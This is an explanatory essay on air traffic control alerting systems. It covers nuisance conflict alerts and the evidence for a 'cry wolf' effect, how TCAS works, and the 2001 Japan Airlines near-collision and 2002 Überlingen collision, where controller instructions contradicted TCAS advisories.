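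Controllers did not respond to 62 percent of conflict alerts at en route centers and 44 percent at terminal facilities, even though any relevant communication with a pilot or another controller counted as a response. For minimum safe altitude warnings (MSAWs), the figures were 91 percent at en route centers and 61 percent at terminal facilities.

Many of these alerts were probably useless. About half of the aircraft involved in en route conflict alerts were on military, training or other special flights whose paths the pilots had often arranged with controllers beforehand. Nearly a third of the en route alerts lasted no longer than one 12-second radar update, too short for any response to take effect. Other nuisance alerts repeated an earlier one, or sounded at a controller position that wasn't handling the aircraft. In the 1990s someone at one FAA facility muted an MSAW speaker with paper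 and masking tape.

Allendoerfer and colleagues checked a larger set of 1,573 conflict alerts and 480 minimum safe altitude warnings (MSAWs) and found that none preceded a recorded operational error, the FAA's term for a controller's loss of separation. This is reassuring, but it doesn't rule out rare failures. When an event doesn't occur in n independent cases, its true rate could still be as high as about 3 ÷ n, which here is one in 524 conflict alerts. At that rate, about 70 of the 36,705 alerts in the original records would have preceded errors.

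The study's method for classifying alerts that got no response is also flawed. Allendoerfer and colleagues counted these alerts as nuisances if no error followed, so if a controller missed a real warning and luck prevented an error, that warning would have counted as a nuisance too.

They argued that so many nuisance alerts were likely to desensitize controllers, and cited research from other fields. In one study, for example, anesthetists responded to only 3.4 percent of operating-room alarms. They also cited a finding that people do better without an automated aid if its reliability is below 70 percent, and suggested that air traffic alerts fell far short of that because more than 80 percent were unnecessary. This comparison is doubtful because the share of alerts that are useful is different from the reliability of the software, and a threshold for one is of little use in judging the other.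 The software in the base-rate example is right 99 percent of the time, although only 9 percent of its alerts are real.

### Testing for a "cry wolf" effect

If false alerts teach controllers to ignore alerts in general, controllers who get more false alerts should miss more true ones or respond to them later. Wickens, Rice and colleagues tested this in *False alerts in air traffic control conflict alerting system* (2009), using radar data on 495 conflict alerts from en route centers. Wickens had earlier commented on the FAA team's analysis.

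In their earlier conference paper, *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control*, Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009) examined 497 alerts from five facilities. They recorded whether each alert was true or false, whether an aircraft then changed its path, how long that took, and whether the aircraft lost separation. In the journal version, 45 percent of the alerts were false, with a range from 28 to 58 percent.

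Controllers at centers with more false alerts left more alerts unanswered, but there was no evidence that the extra unanswered alerts were true ones or that controllers at those centers responded more slowly. Wickens and colleagues found that controllers often changed an aircraft's path before the alert appeared. The researchers concluded that the high false-alert rate did not seem to cause cry-wolf behavior in this setting.

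This is a better test of desensitization than a count of unanswered alerts, because it separates true alerts from false ones. But it compares five centers that also differ in traffic, airspace and staff. If every center had enough false alerts to dull its controllers' reactions, the comparison might not show the effect. The study also covered only conflict alerts at en route centers. The accidents in the NTSB's letter mostly involved terrain, and many happened under approach or tower control, where alarms are audible and controllers may be looking out of a window. In the FAA data, the Southern California facility had 7,393 conflict alerts in a week, an average of one every 82 seconds across all its positions.

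*ATC Signaling Systems* (Ruskin, Corvin and Rice, 2020), a review for the FAA, attributed the result to controllers' professionalism and their constant involvement in the task. That may well be right. If so, the result depends on controllers handling the traffic themselves, and it might not hold for people who mostly watch software do the work.

### A system with two true alerts in eleven months

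A much more extreme case comes from West Africa. *The Impacts of Systematic False Alarms on Air Traffic Controllers' Situation Awareness* (Diack, Blundell and Li, 2024) examined all 315 conflict alerts that one system produced in upper airspace between January and November 2023. Three experienced controllers checked whether each alert involved two real aircraft that were closer than the minimum separation. Only two alerts met both conditions. The paper gives the false-alert rate as 99.9 percent in one place and 99.99 percent in another, but 313 out of 315 is 99.4 percent.

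Of the false alerts, 258 came from a fault in matching position data, not from errors in predicting flight paths. The system combined radar with position reports that aircraft broadcast themselves, and when it failed to match the two, a single aircraft appeared as two at the same altitude with no distance between them. The other 55 false alerts involved two actual aircraft with enough separation. Diack and colleagues traced these to controllers who closed a flight's electronic record just before it left their airspace, probably to reduce their workload.

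Of 26 controllers who answered a survey, 19 said the false alerts increased their workload and 10 said they reduced their awareness of the traffic. Nineteen said they usually analyzed an alert before acknowledging it, even though the alerts were almost never right, and 7 said they simply inhibited it. The survey was small and relied on the controllers' own accounts, and nobody measured whether they responded more slowly to the two true alerts.

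No incident followed any of the 315 alerts. The controllers also had other accurate tools, including one that found conflicts further ahead, so they didn't depend on this one. The alerts came only about once a day, whereas the Atlanta en route center had 4,911 conflict alerts in 14 busy hours, or about 350 an hour across all its sectors. The percentage of alerts that are false doesn't show how often a system interrupts controllers, since one that is wrong nearly every time may interrupt them far less than one that is right half the time.

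### Why the published rates differ

Published rates of unnecessary alerts range from 44 to 99 percent, but they measure different things. Even the FAA team published two sets of rates from what appears to be the same data. The four rates of "unnecessary" alerts in *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments* (Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai, 2008) are identical to the no-response rates in the team's 2007 report. The 2007 report also gave higher estimates, up to 87 percent for conflict alerts and 97 percent for MSAWs.

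The higher figures are easy to reconstruct. At en route centers, 62 percent of conflict alerts got no response and 38 percent got one. Of the aircraft that got a response, 67 percent got it before the alert. Counting those alerts as unnecessary too gives

62 + (0.67 × 38) ≈ 87 percent.

The same method gives 81 percent for terminal facilities. The calculation is rough because the 67 percent figure combines both kinds of facility and counts aircraft instead of alerts.

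| Source | What makes an alert false or unnecessary | Conflict alerts | MSAWs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friedman-Berg and colleagues | Same rates as alerts with no recorded response in 2007 | 62% en route, 44% terminal | 91% en route, 61% terminal |
| Allendoerfer and colleagues, higher estimate | No recorded response, or a response before the alert | 87% en route, 81% terminal | 97% en route, 87% terminal |
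| Wickens and colleagues | No loss of separation was pending | 45% en route | Not studied |
| Diack and colleagues | Fewer than two real aircraft, or enough separation between them | 99.4% | Not studied |

The same alert can count as true or false depending on which of these definitions is used. For example, two jets may be on course to lose separation when the controller tells one to turn. The alert sounds ten seconds later, before the radar has picked up the turn. In its higher estimate, the FAA team would count this alert as unnecessary because the controller had already responded. Wickens and colleagues could count it as true because they looked at where the tracks were heading. Ruskin and colleagues would call it false because the controller had found the problem first.

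The studies also differ in what counts as a response. Among aircraft that got a response to a conflict alert in the FAA study, 91 percent received a warning about other traffic, but only about a third got a new altitude, speed, heading or route. If a controller pointed out the other aircraft and left both on course, the FAA team counted that as a response, but the radar data that Wickens and colleagues used would not show one.

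The 45 percent and 87 percent figures are therefore compatible. Roughly half of en route conflict alerts were for real problems, many of which the controller already knew about.

### Controllers who act before the alert

A controller who does nothing when an alert sounds may have already turned the aircraft rather than ignored the warning, and the FAA team's timings suggest that this is common. When controllers warned pilots about other traffic before the alert, they typically did so about 95 seconds ahead. Instructions given before the alert came about 86 seconds ahead. Some of those instructions may have been routine and happened to resolve the conflict, since the team could clearly tie only 18 of 125 first instructions to it. The traffic warnings are stronger evidence, because a controller who gives one has seen the other aircraft.

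Late responses are harder to interpret. When a controller's first action came after the alert and was an ordinary instruction, the median delay was 88 seconds. The controller could have distrusted the alert, or could have assessed the situation and decided it could wait. Allendoerfer and colleagues favored the second explanation, which is consistent with the lack of recorded errors.

But a controller who acts before most alerts still needs the few that warn of a conflict they haven't seen. Someone who has found dozens of alerts redundant may reasonably assume that the next one is too, and the controllers near Gillespie Field had no other sign that they were wrong. We can learn little from how often controllers act early about how well they respond when they have missed something.

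Wickens and colleagues found that when a conflict was difficult to visualize, controllers relied more on the alert to find it but complied with it less. In these cases, early action is least likely and the alert is most useful. Controllers may comply less because they find it hard to believe that two tracks conflict when they can't see why.

### Reducing nuisance alerts without switching them off

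Allendoerfer and colleagues wanted the FAA to make reducing nuisance alerts a top priority. Wickens and colleagues saw no need for substantial changes to the software, though they thought it could help more with conflicts that are hard to visualize. The NTSB had asked for alerts that reliably get a controller's attention, and suggested that the alarm could continue until the controller clicked on the aircraft. The click would show that someone had noticed the alarm, but it would also add a task to every nuisance alert. The NTSB warned that more noticeable alarms would not work unless the FAA also dealt with false MSAWs.

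Allendoerfer and colleagues proposed grading alerts by urgency. A distant conflict would produce only small flashing red letters. As the conflict got closer, the aircraft's whole label would turn red and a slow, low tone would sound. An imminent loss of separation would trigger fast flashing and a high tone. Designers could then keep a long look-ahead without sounding an alarm for every doubtful prediction. Experiments in other settings suggested that graded alerts reduce the harm from false alerts, but the FAA still had to test them with controllers.

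Their other main proposal was a snooze function. A controller could silence an alert, but it would return if the aircraft were still in conflict 20 seconds later, or if the predicted loss of separation had moved from 75 seconds away to 45. Controllers could not silence an alert that was already that urgent when it first appeared. The suppression at Guam had no such limit and stayed in place until investigators found it after the crash.

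## How the airborne collision avoidance system came to instruct pilots, 1981 to 2001

Unlike conflict alert and MSAW, TCAS can still warn a crew if the controller, the ground radar or the radio channel fails.

The search for an airborne collision avoidance system began after two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon on June 30, 1956, killing 128 people, according to the Flight Safety Foundation. The FAA describes the designs that preceded TCAS in a booklet on that system. The earliest tried to detect other aircraft without any cooperation from them. This proved impractical, partly because two crews avoiding each other need complementary maneuvers, which their equipment cannot coordinate without a reliable link. Designs from the late 1960s and early 1970s worked in staged encounters, but the FAA and the airlines concluded that they would sound too many unnecessary alarms near busy airports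 and lose the crews' trust. These designs also protected only against aircraft with the same equipment.

In the mid-1970s engineers built a collision avoidance system around the transponders that airliners, military aircraft and many private aircraft already carried to answer ground radar. An airline could protect its aircraft against most others without their owners having to buy new equipment. A 1978 collision between a light aircraft and an airliner over San Diego made the work more urgent, and in 1981 the FAA decided to develop this design into TCAS.

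Using transponders made TCAS practical but less independent of ground radar than it seems. Both systems get an aircraft's altitude from its transponder, so an error in that altitude affects both. TCAS cannot detect an aircraft whose transponder is off.

Congress required TCAS after an airliner and a private aircraft collided over Cerritos, California, in 1986. The FAA's 1989 rule covered passenger aircraft with more than 30 seats, and Congress later moved the deadline from the end of 1991 to the end of 1993. European authorities required TCAS on large aircraft from January 1, 2000, and Japan followed on January 4, 2001. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency that sets aviation standards, set January 1, 2003 as the date for the rest of the world.

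### From a transponder reply to an instruction

TCAS works in a repeating cycle:

1. It picks up the identity signal that a modern transponder broadcasts every second, and sends that aircraft a radio interrogation. It interrogates distant aircraft every five seconds and close ones every second.
2. From each reply it works out the other aircraft's distance, direction and altitude. A series of replies gives the closing speed and the rate of climb or descent.
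3. It divides the distance by the closing speed to estimate the time to closest approach. It also estimates when the two aircraft will reach the same altitude.
4. If the aircraft are converging and the time falls below a first threshold, it issues a traffic advisory. The other aircraft's symbol turns yellow and a voice calls "Traffic, traffic."
5. At a second, shorter threshold it issues a resolution advisory. It selects a vertical maneuver that gives enough distance while disturbing the flight path as little as possible. The symbol turns red, a voice calls "Climb, climb, climb" or "Descend, descend, descend," and a display shows the vertical speed to fly.
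6. If the other aircraft also has TCAS, the two units exchange their choices by data link, so that one crew gets a climb and the other a descent.
7. It keeps checking, and can strengthen the instruction, for example from 1,500 to 2,500 feet a minute. When the danger has passed, it announces "Clear of conflict."

The FAA credits the use of time instead of distance to John Morrell, an engineer at the manufacturer Bendix. Suppose another aircraft is 8 nautical miles away and the gap is shrinking at 720 knots, or 12 nautical miles a minute. The time to closest approach is

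8 ÷ 12 × 60 = 40 seconds.

At cruising altitude, the thresholds are 48 seconds for a traffic advisory and 35 seconds for a resolution advisory, so the crew would already have the first and would get the second in five seconds. A slowly overtaking aircraft at the same distance would not trigger an advisory yet.

### Why a crew must not do the opposite

Suppose two jets are at the same altitude. One crew is advised to climb and the other to descend, and each has 25 seconds to maneuver at 1,500 feet a minute, enough to move 625 feet. If both crews obey, the jets pass 1,250 feet apart. If the first crew ignores its advisory and stays level, the jets still pass 625 feet apart. If the first crew descends instead, both jets lose 625 feet and meet at the same altitude.

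Maneuvering opposite to an advisory is therefore much worse than not responding, because the other crew is following its own advisory. European guidance at the time warned that a crew that didn't follow an advisory made the other aircraft's TCAS less effective than if the crew's own aircraft had no TCAS. An aircraft without TCAS sends no choice of direction, so the other unit can choose a maneuver based on how that aircraft is moving. Once two units had coordinated, version 6.04a, the software of the 1990s, could not reverse the directions if one crew went the wrong way.

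The FAA's safety studies found that TCAS would cut near midair collisions by more than 90 percent, even counting the few it would cause. That estimate depended on crews responding as the software's designers expected. Kuchar and Drumm (2007), in *The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System*, reported that the rate of midair collisions among jet transports had fallen about tenfold since 1970, but ground surveillance had also improved over that period, so it is hard to tell how much of the drop was due to TCAS.

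### What controllers could not see

Radar displays did not show resolution advisories. A controller learned of one only if the crew reported it by radio. Until then, the controller either saw the aircraft leave its assigned altitude for no apparent reason or, because the display was several seconds behind, did not yet see it leave.

Once a pilot reported an advisory from the collision avoidance system, ICAO's procedures required the controller to stop trying to change that aircraft's path until the pilot reported returning to the original clearance. Meanwhile, the controller was to pass on information about other traffic. But a crew with an advisory has to disconnect the autopilot, fly the maneuver and look for the other aircraft, all in about half a minute. ICAO asked for the report "as soon as practicable," which crews could take to mean after the danger was over. Because the rule applied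 only after that report, it might take effect too late to keep the controller from interfering.

### Unnecessary advisories and the software changes

The FAA tested TCAS on airline flights before requiring it. In 1982 Piedmont Airlines flew a prototype for about 900 hours with the displays hidden from the pilots while observers watched. In 1987 its pilots flew about 1,200 hours with the displays visible and could act on the advisories. United and Northwest then flew about 4,500 hours combined. Almost all the participants concluded that TCAS was safe, effective and ready for wider use.

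After regular service began in June 1990, crews got nuisance alerts at low altitude and when aircraft were about to level off, problems that these trials had not settled. Suppose one aircraft is cruising and another is climbing at 3,000 feet a minute toward a level 1,000 feet below it. When the climbing aircraft is 1,500 feet below the other, TCAS calculates that they will be at the same altitude in 30 seconds. The climbing crew intends to level off in 10 seconds, but TCAS has no information about the altitude the controller assigned. Conflict alert had the same weakness with planned turns. Version 6.04a, published in 1993, was mainly intended to reduce these nuisance alerts.

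The FAA had calculated from radar data that 90 percent of advisories would need a vertical movement of less than 300 feet, so an aircraft following one was unlikely to disturb other traffic. But an evaluation that began in late 1991 showed that crews often moved much farther, which the FAA said had an adverse effect on controllers and the air traffic control system. When flights are separated vertically by 1,000 feet, a crew that overreacts can climb away from one aircraft and toward another.

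Version 7.0, approved in December 1997, was meant to produce fewer advisories and smaller deviations. The FAA also changed the displays, the spoken messages and pilot training. One addition was a filter for aircraft that would pass safely to one side. Dividing distance by closing speed doesn't separate these well from real threats. If two jets with a relative speed of 720 knots are going to pass 2 miles apart, then 30 seconds beforehand they are 6.3 miles apart and closing at about 683 knots, which gives

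6.3 ÷ 683 × 3,600 ≈ 33 seconds.

Two jets can fall below the 35-second threshold even though they will miss each other by 2 miles. Version 7.0 allowed TCAS to reverse a pair of coordinated advisories in some encounters. European authorities required this version from 2000, but many aircraft elsewhere kept 6.04a.

### Two Japan Airlines jets, January 31, 2001

On the afternoon of January 31, 2001, Japan Airlines flight 907, a Boeing 747 with 427 people on board, was climbing out of Tokyo toward 39,000 feet. Flight 958, a DC-10 with 250 people, was cruising toward Tokyo at 37,000 feet. Both had TCAS version 6.04a. A trainee controller was handling both flights under supervision, and he and his supervisor had forgotten flight 958. The trainee had been busy trying to reach an American Airlines flight, and during a quieter period afterward the supervisor reviewed the trainee's earlier work with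 him.

Japan's Aircraft and Railway Accidents Investigation Commission reconstructed what followed from radar, radio and flight recordings. The conflict alert should have appeared three minutes before the jets lost separation, but it appeared only 56 seconds before they passed each other because it projected straight paths and flight 907 had just begun a left turn.

| Seconds before the jets passed | Controllers | TCAS |
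|---|---|---|
| 56 | Conflict alert appears | |
| 53 to 52 | | Traffic advisories on both aircraft |
| 44 | Trainee tells 907 to descend, meaning 958 | |
| 37 to 36 | | 958: descend; 907: climb |
| 33 | Trainee tells 958 to turn; no reply | |
| 22 | Trainee tells 958 to turn further; no reply | 958: increase descent |
| 16 | Supervisor tells "957" to descend; no such flight is in the area | |
| 9 | Supervisor tells 907 to climb; no reply | |
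| 5 | | 907: increase climb |

The trainee's plan to descend flight 958 was sound, and it matched the advisory that the DC-10's crew got seven seconds later, but he used the wrong call sign. The 747's crew read the instruction back with their own flight number, and the recording of their reply includes the TCAS voice in the cockpit saying "Climb, climb, climb." The supervisor heard something like an alarm in the background, but neither controller noticed that the wrong aircraft had answered.

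The 747's captain had already closed the throttles and begun to descend when the climb advisory sounded. He kept descending. He told investigators that he thought the controller had the whole traffic picture, and that he could see the DC-10, which looked level. He also feared that the aircraft might stall if he pulled up with so little thrust at that altitude. Each reason was plausible given what he knew. But when he overrode TCAS, he lacked the most important fact, which was that the DC-10's crew had an advisory to descend.

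The 747 pilot's traffic display could not show him the other crew's advisory. It showed an arrow beside an aircraft only once that aircraft was climbing or descending, and the arrow for the DC-10 appeared 19 seconds after his own advisory. He could have worked out the other crew's instruction if he had known that TCAS gives paired aircraft opposite directions. The DC-10's operating manual explained this prominently, but the 747's mentioned coordination only once in several pages on TCAS and didn't explain that the directions were opposite.

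The DC-10's crew followed their advisory and extended the speed brakes to descend faster. For the last 20 seconds, the recorded altitudes of the two jets stayed within about 200 feet of each other. Just before they met, the DC-10's pilots saw the 747 descending with them and pulled up, while the 747's captain pushed the nose down further. The 747 passed underneath. Fullbrook (2002) gave the gap as 10 meters (about 33 feet), the 747 captain's estimate. *Near collision over Yaizu* (2022), in EUROCONTROL's ACAS II Bulletin, put it at 130 feet.

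The dive threw people and drinks carts against the 747's ceiling, and one cart lodged above the panels. The dive injured 100 people, nine of them seriously. Nobody on the DC-10 was hurt. According to the ACAS II Bulletin, if the 747's captain had followed the first advisory, the 747 would have been at 37,800 feet when the jets passed, about 2,000 feet above the DC-10.

In the final seconds, both crews departed from their advisories and avoided a collision by eye. This only weakly supports letting pilots choose between TCAS and their own view. Investigators found that crews could hardly judge another aircraft's vertical movement at that speed and altitude until it was very close, and the 747 captain's earlier visual judgment had helped bring the jets close together.

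After the conflict alert, every one of the six radio calls between the controllers and the two aircraft contained a mistake or went unanswered. The DC-10's crew reported their advisory 10 seconds after the jets had passed, in line with the airline's manuals, which called for a report once the maneuver was complete. The commission pointed out that an earlier report might have helped the 747's crew as well as the controllers, because both crews were on the same frequency.

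### The rules before July 2002

The FAA had already warned American airlines of the danger that the 747's captain missed. Its guidance said that air traffic control (ATC) might unknowingly contradict a resolution advisory (RA), and that two aircraft could then follow each other up or down. The FAA instructed crews, "do not maneuver contrary to the RA based on ATC instructions". The commission compared this guidance with the rules elsewhere.

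| Source of the rule | If the controller and TCAS conflict | Warning against doing the opposite |
|---|---|---|
| FAA guidance | Follow TCAS | Yes |
| Joint European guidance | Follow TCAS | Yes |
| British guidance | Follow TCAS | Yes |
| ICAO operating procedures | Not covered | Only in separate, nonbinding technical guidance |
| Japanese government circular | Not covered | No |
| Japan Airlines manuals | Not covered | In the flight manual, but not in the operating manuals crews normally used |

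Even the stricter rules left crews some discretion. American crews could decline to follow an advisory if it would endanger the flight or if they definitely had the other aircraft in sight. British crews could disregard one only if they saw the other aircraft and decided they didn't need to change course. The British rule suited coordination between the two aircraft better, because it let a crew stay on course but never do the opposite of what the advisory instructed. ICAO, by contrast, let captains use their "best judgment and full authority" to resolve a conflict.

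Flight International reported that Russian regulations, the flight manual of the Tupolev Tu-154M airliner and the TCAS manufacturer's own guidance all gave controllers' instructions precedence over a TCAS advisory. Two crews in the same encounter could therefore each follow their own rules and both descend.

In an interim report published on June 22, 2001, Japanese investigators asked the government to review communication between pilots and controllers, improve controllers' training, and study how pilots respond to collision warnings (The Japan Times, *JAL near collision report released*, 2001). They did not ask for a rule that TCAS should prevail. Japan's aviation authority then planned to show advisories on controllers' radar displays, starting at its en route centers in the 2003 fiscal year. In September 2001, Japan Airlines ordered its crews to comply with advisories immediately and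 warned that maneuvering opposite to an advisory could greatly reduce separation.

In their final report, dated July 12, 2002, the investigators asked ICAO to state explicitly that, with a few limited exceptions, pilots should always follow a resolution advisory, even when a controller instructs otherwise. They also wanted ICAO's operating procedures to describe the danger of maneuvering opposite to an advisory and to require crews to report an advisory before the conflict was over, unless flying the maneuver made that difficult.

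By then a Tu-154M and a Boeing 757 had collided near Überlingen, Germany, on July 1. Germany's accident investigation bureau, the BFU, later found in *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004) that the international, national and company rules on TCAS were incomplete and partly contradictory. ICAO's *Airborne Collision Avoidance System II (ACAS II)* (2003) noted that in both accidents a controller had contradicted an advisory and a crew had done the opposite of what TCAS instructed.

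## The Überlingen collision of 1 July 2002

Bashkirian Airlines flight 2937, a Tupolev Tu-154M, was carrying 60 passengers and nine crew from Moscow to Barcelona. DHL flight 611, a Boeing 757 freighter with two pilots, was flying from Bergamo to Brussels. Their paths crossed at right angles near Lake Constance, in airspace that Germany had delegated to the Swiss control center in Zurich. Both jets had version 7 of TCAS, and the BFU found no evidence that either unit malfunctioned.

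At 21:26:36 UTC the Zurich controller cleared the Boeing to climb to 36,000 feet, which it reached about three minutes later. The Tupolev was also at 36,000 feet when its crew first called him at 21:30:11. The jets were then about 64 nautical miles apart, and he did not notice that they were converging. He could have separated them by sending the Tupolev down to 35,000 feet, an altitude its flight strip already showed for a later part of the route.

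The Tupolev's crew noticed the Boeing before the controller did. From about 21:33 they discussed a symbol on their TCAS display, and at 21:34:36 one of the pilots saw the other aircraft and then read the altitude difference as zero. In the Boeing, the copilot had just handed over the controls and gone to the lavatory at the back of the cockpit.

### The last 50 seconds

The timeline combines the BFU's account with the second-by-second record in its appendices, the first of which is *Reconstruction of flightpath of B757-200 and TU154M according to radardata*.

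| Time (UTC) | In the aircraft | The controller |
|---|---|---|
| 21:34:42 | Traffic advisories sound in both jets, almost 10 miles apart | Has no way to see or hear the advisories |
| 21:34:49 | The Tupolev's crew start to descend before the call ends | Has seen the conflict; tells the Tupolev to descend to 35,000 feet |
| 21:34:56 | TCAS instructs the Boeing to descend and the Tupolev to climb | Finishes his call, unaware of either instruction |
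| 21:34:59 | The Tupolev's crew discuss the contradiction | Has had no reply |
| 21:35:00 | | A conflict alert sounds in the control room; nobody hears it |
| 21:35:03 | The Tupolev's crew then acknowledge and keep descending | Repeats the instruction |
| 21:35:10 | TCAS instructs the Boeing to descend faster | Believes the Boeing is level |
| 21:35:13 | The Boeing is already near 35,600 feet | Tells the Tupolev that the other aircraft is at 36,000 feet |
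| 21:35:19 | The Boeing's crew report a "TCAS descent" | Has turned to another flight and does not hear them |
| 21:35:24 | TCAS instructs the Tupolev to climb faster | His display now shows the Boeing descending, but he is busy with the other flight |
| 21:35:32 | The jets collide at 34,890 feet | Believes he has solved the problem |

All 71 people on the two aircraft died.

An instructor in the Tupolev's right-hand seat was in command, and the captain he was supervising was flying. The instructor ordered the descent while the controller was still speaking, so the nose was already going down when the climb advisory sounded. A copilot in a rear seat, who had no official duties on the flight, pointed out that the TCAS advisory was to climb. "He is guiding us down," the instructor answered, meaning the controller. The BFU assumed that the crew would have followed TCAS if the controller's instruction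 had not come first.

This disagreement delayed the crew's reply to the controller. Because he had heard no reply, he repeated the instruction more emphatically. The pilots took the repetition as further confirmation that they should descend, and it ended their discussion. The controller then told them that the other aircraft was at their 2 o'clock, ahead and to the right. It was actually ahead and to the left, so the instructor searched the wrong part of the sky.

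The Boeing's captain obeyed his advisory within two seconds, but he was flying alone until his copilot returned to his seat. The controller and the Tupolev's crew were also using the frequency for much of that time. When the Boeing's pilots reported their descent, 23 seconds after the advisory, both started speaking at once and gave the wrong flight number. A pilot on the controller's other frequency called at the same moment.

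### Two plans that would each have worked

The controller's instruction came too late to preserve the required separation, but it could still have prevented the collision. If the Boeing had stayed at 36,000 feet, the Tupolev would have crossed below it by

36,000 − 34,890 = 1,110 feet.

The BFU also concluded that the instruction would have averted the collision if TCAS had not reacted.

EUROCONTROL simulated the encounter for the investigators and found that the jets would also have passed safely if both crews had obeyed their first TCAS advisories. If each crew had taken five seconds to respond and then climbed or descended at 1,500 feet a minute for the remaining 31 seconds, each jet would have moved about 775 feet, and they would have passed roughly 1,550 feet apart. The actual separation would have been somewhat smaller because the Tupolev first had to stop descending.

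The controller's plan required the Boeing to stay level, and the TCAS plan required the Tupolev to climb. TCAS told the Boeing to descend because it was about 50 feet lower, so the jets would not have to cross each other's altitude. If the Tupolev had been the lower aircraft, TCAS would probably have told it to descend, as the controller did.

The timing of the contradiction was less of an accident. Zurich's minimum separation that night was 7 miles, because of maintenance on the radar system, and the jets were closing at about 710 knots. They would cover the last 7 miles in

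7 ÷ 710 × 3,600 ≈ 35 seconds,

which is also the threshold for a resolution advisory at that altitude. In an encounter at this speed, a controller who steps in just before separation is lost will be speaking at about the moment TCAS issues its instructions.

Version 7 of TCAS could reverse advisories, but its designers set several conditions to avoid frequent reversals, which might reduce crews' trust in the system. One required the aircraft to already be more than 100 feet apart in the new direction. The two jets descended at nearly the same rate and stayed within 100 feet of each other, so TCAS never reversed the advisories. EUROCONTROL calculated that a modification developed before the accident would have produced a reversal that would have separated the jets if the Boeing's crew had followed it.

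### One controller at two workstations

Zurich had once scheduled three controllers for the night shift, so that two could work while the third rested. When staff shortages reduced the shift to two, controllers kept taking long rests, which left one working alone. Managers had known about this for years and tolerated it. At about 21:15 on the night of the accident, the second controller went to a lounge out of calling distance. Neither man knew that a delayed Airbus A320 was going to land at Friedrichshafen, a regional airport whose approaches Zurich also handled.

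The Airbus needed its own radar display and radio frequency. The controller set these up at the next workstation and moved between the two workstations on his chair. The displays had different scales, which made distances easier to misjudge. Pilots on one frequency could not hear those on the other, so they sometimes called him at the same time. Zurich's manual required a controller to give unrestricted attention to guiding an aircraft to its final approach.

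Meanwhile, technicians were changing the computer systems so that the center could redraw its upper sectors. At 21:13 they began switching the controller's displays to a fallback mode. He could still see each aircraft's position and altitude, but the system no longer automatically matched new radar targets with their flight plans. He also lost the visual conflict alert and a scale bar for judging distance. The company had added that bar after an incident in May 2001, when the same controller, also working alone, let two aircraft get too close.

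Zurich did have rules for a controller working alone, which the BFU's appendices reproduce. They make a useful comparison with the conditions that night.

| Rule for a controller working alone | Conditions on July 1 |
|---|---|
| Radar and communication systems work properly | Radar in fallback mode and telephones out of order |
| The visual conflict alert is on | Off |
| A supervisor frequently checks the traffic load | The supervisor had left at about 21:00 |
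| The controller can call on a colleague at a neighboring sector | His only colleague was in the lounge |
| A headset is available | He could not use one at two workstations |

None of these rules applied, because they covered daytime work and the company did not class the night shift as single-controller operation.

Other people in the room might have helped. Managers had assigned a technical expert to support the controller and had kept a system manager on duty, but nobody told the controller what either man was there to do. He mistook the expert for another technician. One of the two assistants knew there was a mobile phone at the supervisor's desk, but never mentioned it to the controller, who didn't know about it. The assistants avoided commenting on how controllers worked because some controllers thought such comments overstepped an assistant's role.

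### The missing alert and the unanswered telephone

The visual conflict alert would have appeared on both of the controller's displays about two and a half minutes before the collision. To preserve separation with a normal descent, he had to instruct the Tupolev by 21:33:49. The alert would have come nearly 50 seconds before that deadline and almost two minutes before he actually intervened.

It is unclear whether the controller knew the visual alert was off. The BFU stated in its findings that he was not aware of it, but wrote in its summary that he remembered only later. The display did not show that the alert was missing. The company's written announcements of the fallback mode did not explain that controllers would lose the alert, and neither he nor the other controller had read them.

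The main computer was still running in the background and could trigger an audible alert through a separate loudspeaker. The alert sounded once, 32 seconds before the collision. Nobody in the room noticed it, although later tests found no fault. Hearing it would probably not have helped, since the controller had already told the Tupolev to descend and still could not see that the Boeing was descending.

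Telephone problems took up time in which the controller might have noticed the conflict himself. When a technician asked to switch off the main telephone system, he refused because he needed it. A few minutes later the departing system manager asked again, saying that a backup was available and promising that the main system would be back in about 15 minutes. The controller agreed, and the main lines went off at 21:23. The backup then developed a fault. He tried seven times to reach Friedrichshafen about the Airbus, and another number found by an assistant didn't work either. He eventually decided to have the Airbus's crew contact the airport themselves.

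Controllers in Karlsruhe, the neighboring German center, could see both jets. Their conflict alert went off at 21:33:24, more than two minutes before the collision. From 21:33:36 they tried eleven times to call Zurich, even using a priority button, and heard a busy signal at first and later a ringing tone. Zurich's main telephone system was working again at 21:34:37, but nobody told the controller there. He left four calls unanswered in the last 48 seconds before the collision, three of them from Karlsruhe. By then he was trying to separate the jets or dealing with the Airbus, and he had no reason to think the telephone worked.

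### What the crews had read about TCAS

The Tupolev's crew had learned about TCAS from documents that supported both sides of their argument. The manufacturer's guide described TCAS as "a backup to the ATC (Air Traffic Control) system", which a pilot could take to mean that the controller came first. But the same guide required pilots to follow an advisory without delay if it conflicted with a clearance, except in an emergency.

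The Tu-154M manual was even more contradictory. One passage ranked "the correct execution of all instructions issued by ATC" among the most important means of avoiding a collision and described TCAS as "an additional instrument". Another presented TCAS as an aid when the crew had no contact with air traffic control. The required response to a climb advisory appeared under the heading "Recommendation to the crew". Yet the manual also prohibited any maneuver contrary to an advisory, so a crew that received opposite instructions from the controller and TCAS could not comply with all of its provisions.

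The Boeing's crew had clearer guidance in their company's manual, which required them to start following an advisory immediately and never to maneuver in the opposite direction. They could disregard an advisory only if they had positively identified the other aircraft and were certain that they did not need to change course.

The FAA's accident summary, *Tupolev TU154M and Boeing 757-200*, attributes the collision to this difference, with each crew following the procedures it had been taught. That overstates the quality of the Tupolev crew's training and slightly misrepresents their manual, which also prohibited maneuvers opposite to an advisory. The crew's course was scheduled to last 48 hours, far longer than the part-day class the Boeing's pilots attended, but it included no simulator practice. According to their airline, the Tupolev's pilots had never experienced a TCAS event in flight.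 The Boeing's pilots had practiced in a simulator, though not with a controller contradicting an advisory.

The BFU offered three possible reasons for the instructor's choice and could not decide among them. He may have had great confidence in controllers, doubted TCAS, or not known that the other aircraft would normally receive the opposite instruction. The Japan Airlines captain in the near-collision of 2001 had also trusted the controller's picture of the traffic and had not considered the other crew's advisory.

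### The official causes and the objections to them

The BFU named two immediate causes. The controller noticed the conflict too late and gave his instruction when he could no longer ensure separation, and the Tupolev's crew kept descending after TCAS told them to climb. It also named three systemic causes:

- Aviation authorities had not properly integrated TCAS into the wider system, and the rules and manuals were incomplete and partly contradictory.
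- The Swiss company's managers had not ensured that controllers continuously staffed every open workstation at night.
- The managers had tolerated for years the custom of one controller working while the other rested.

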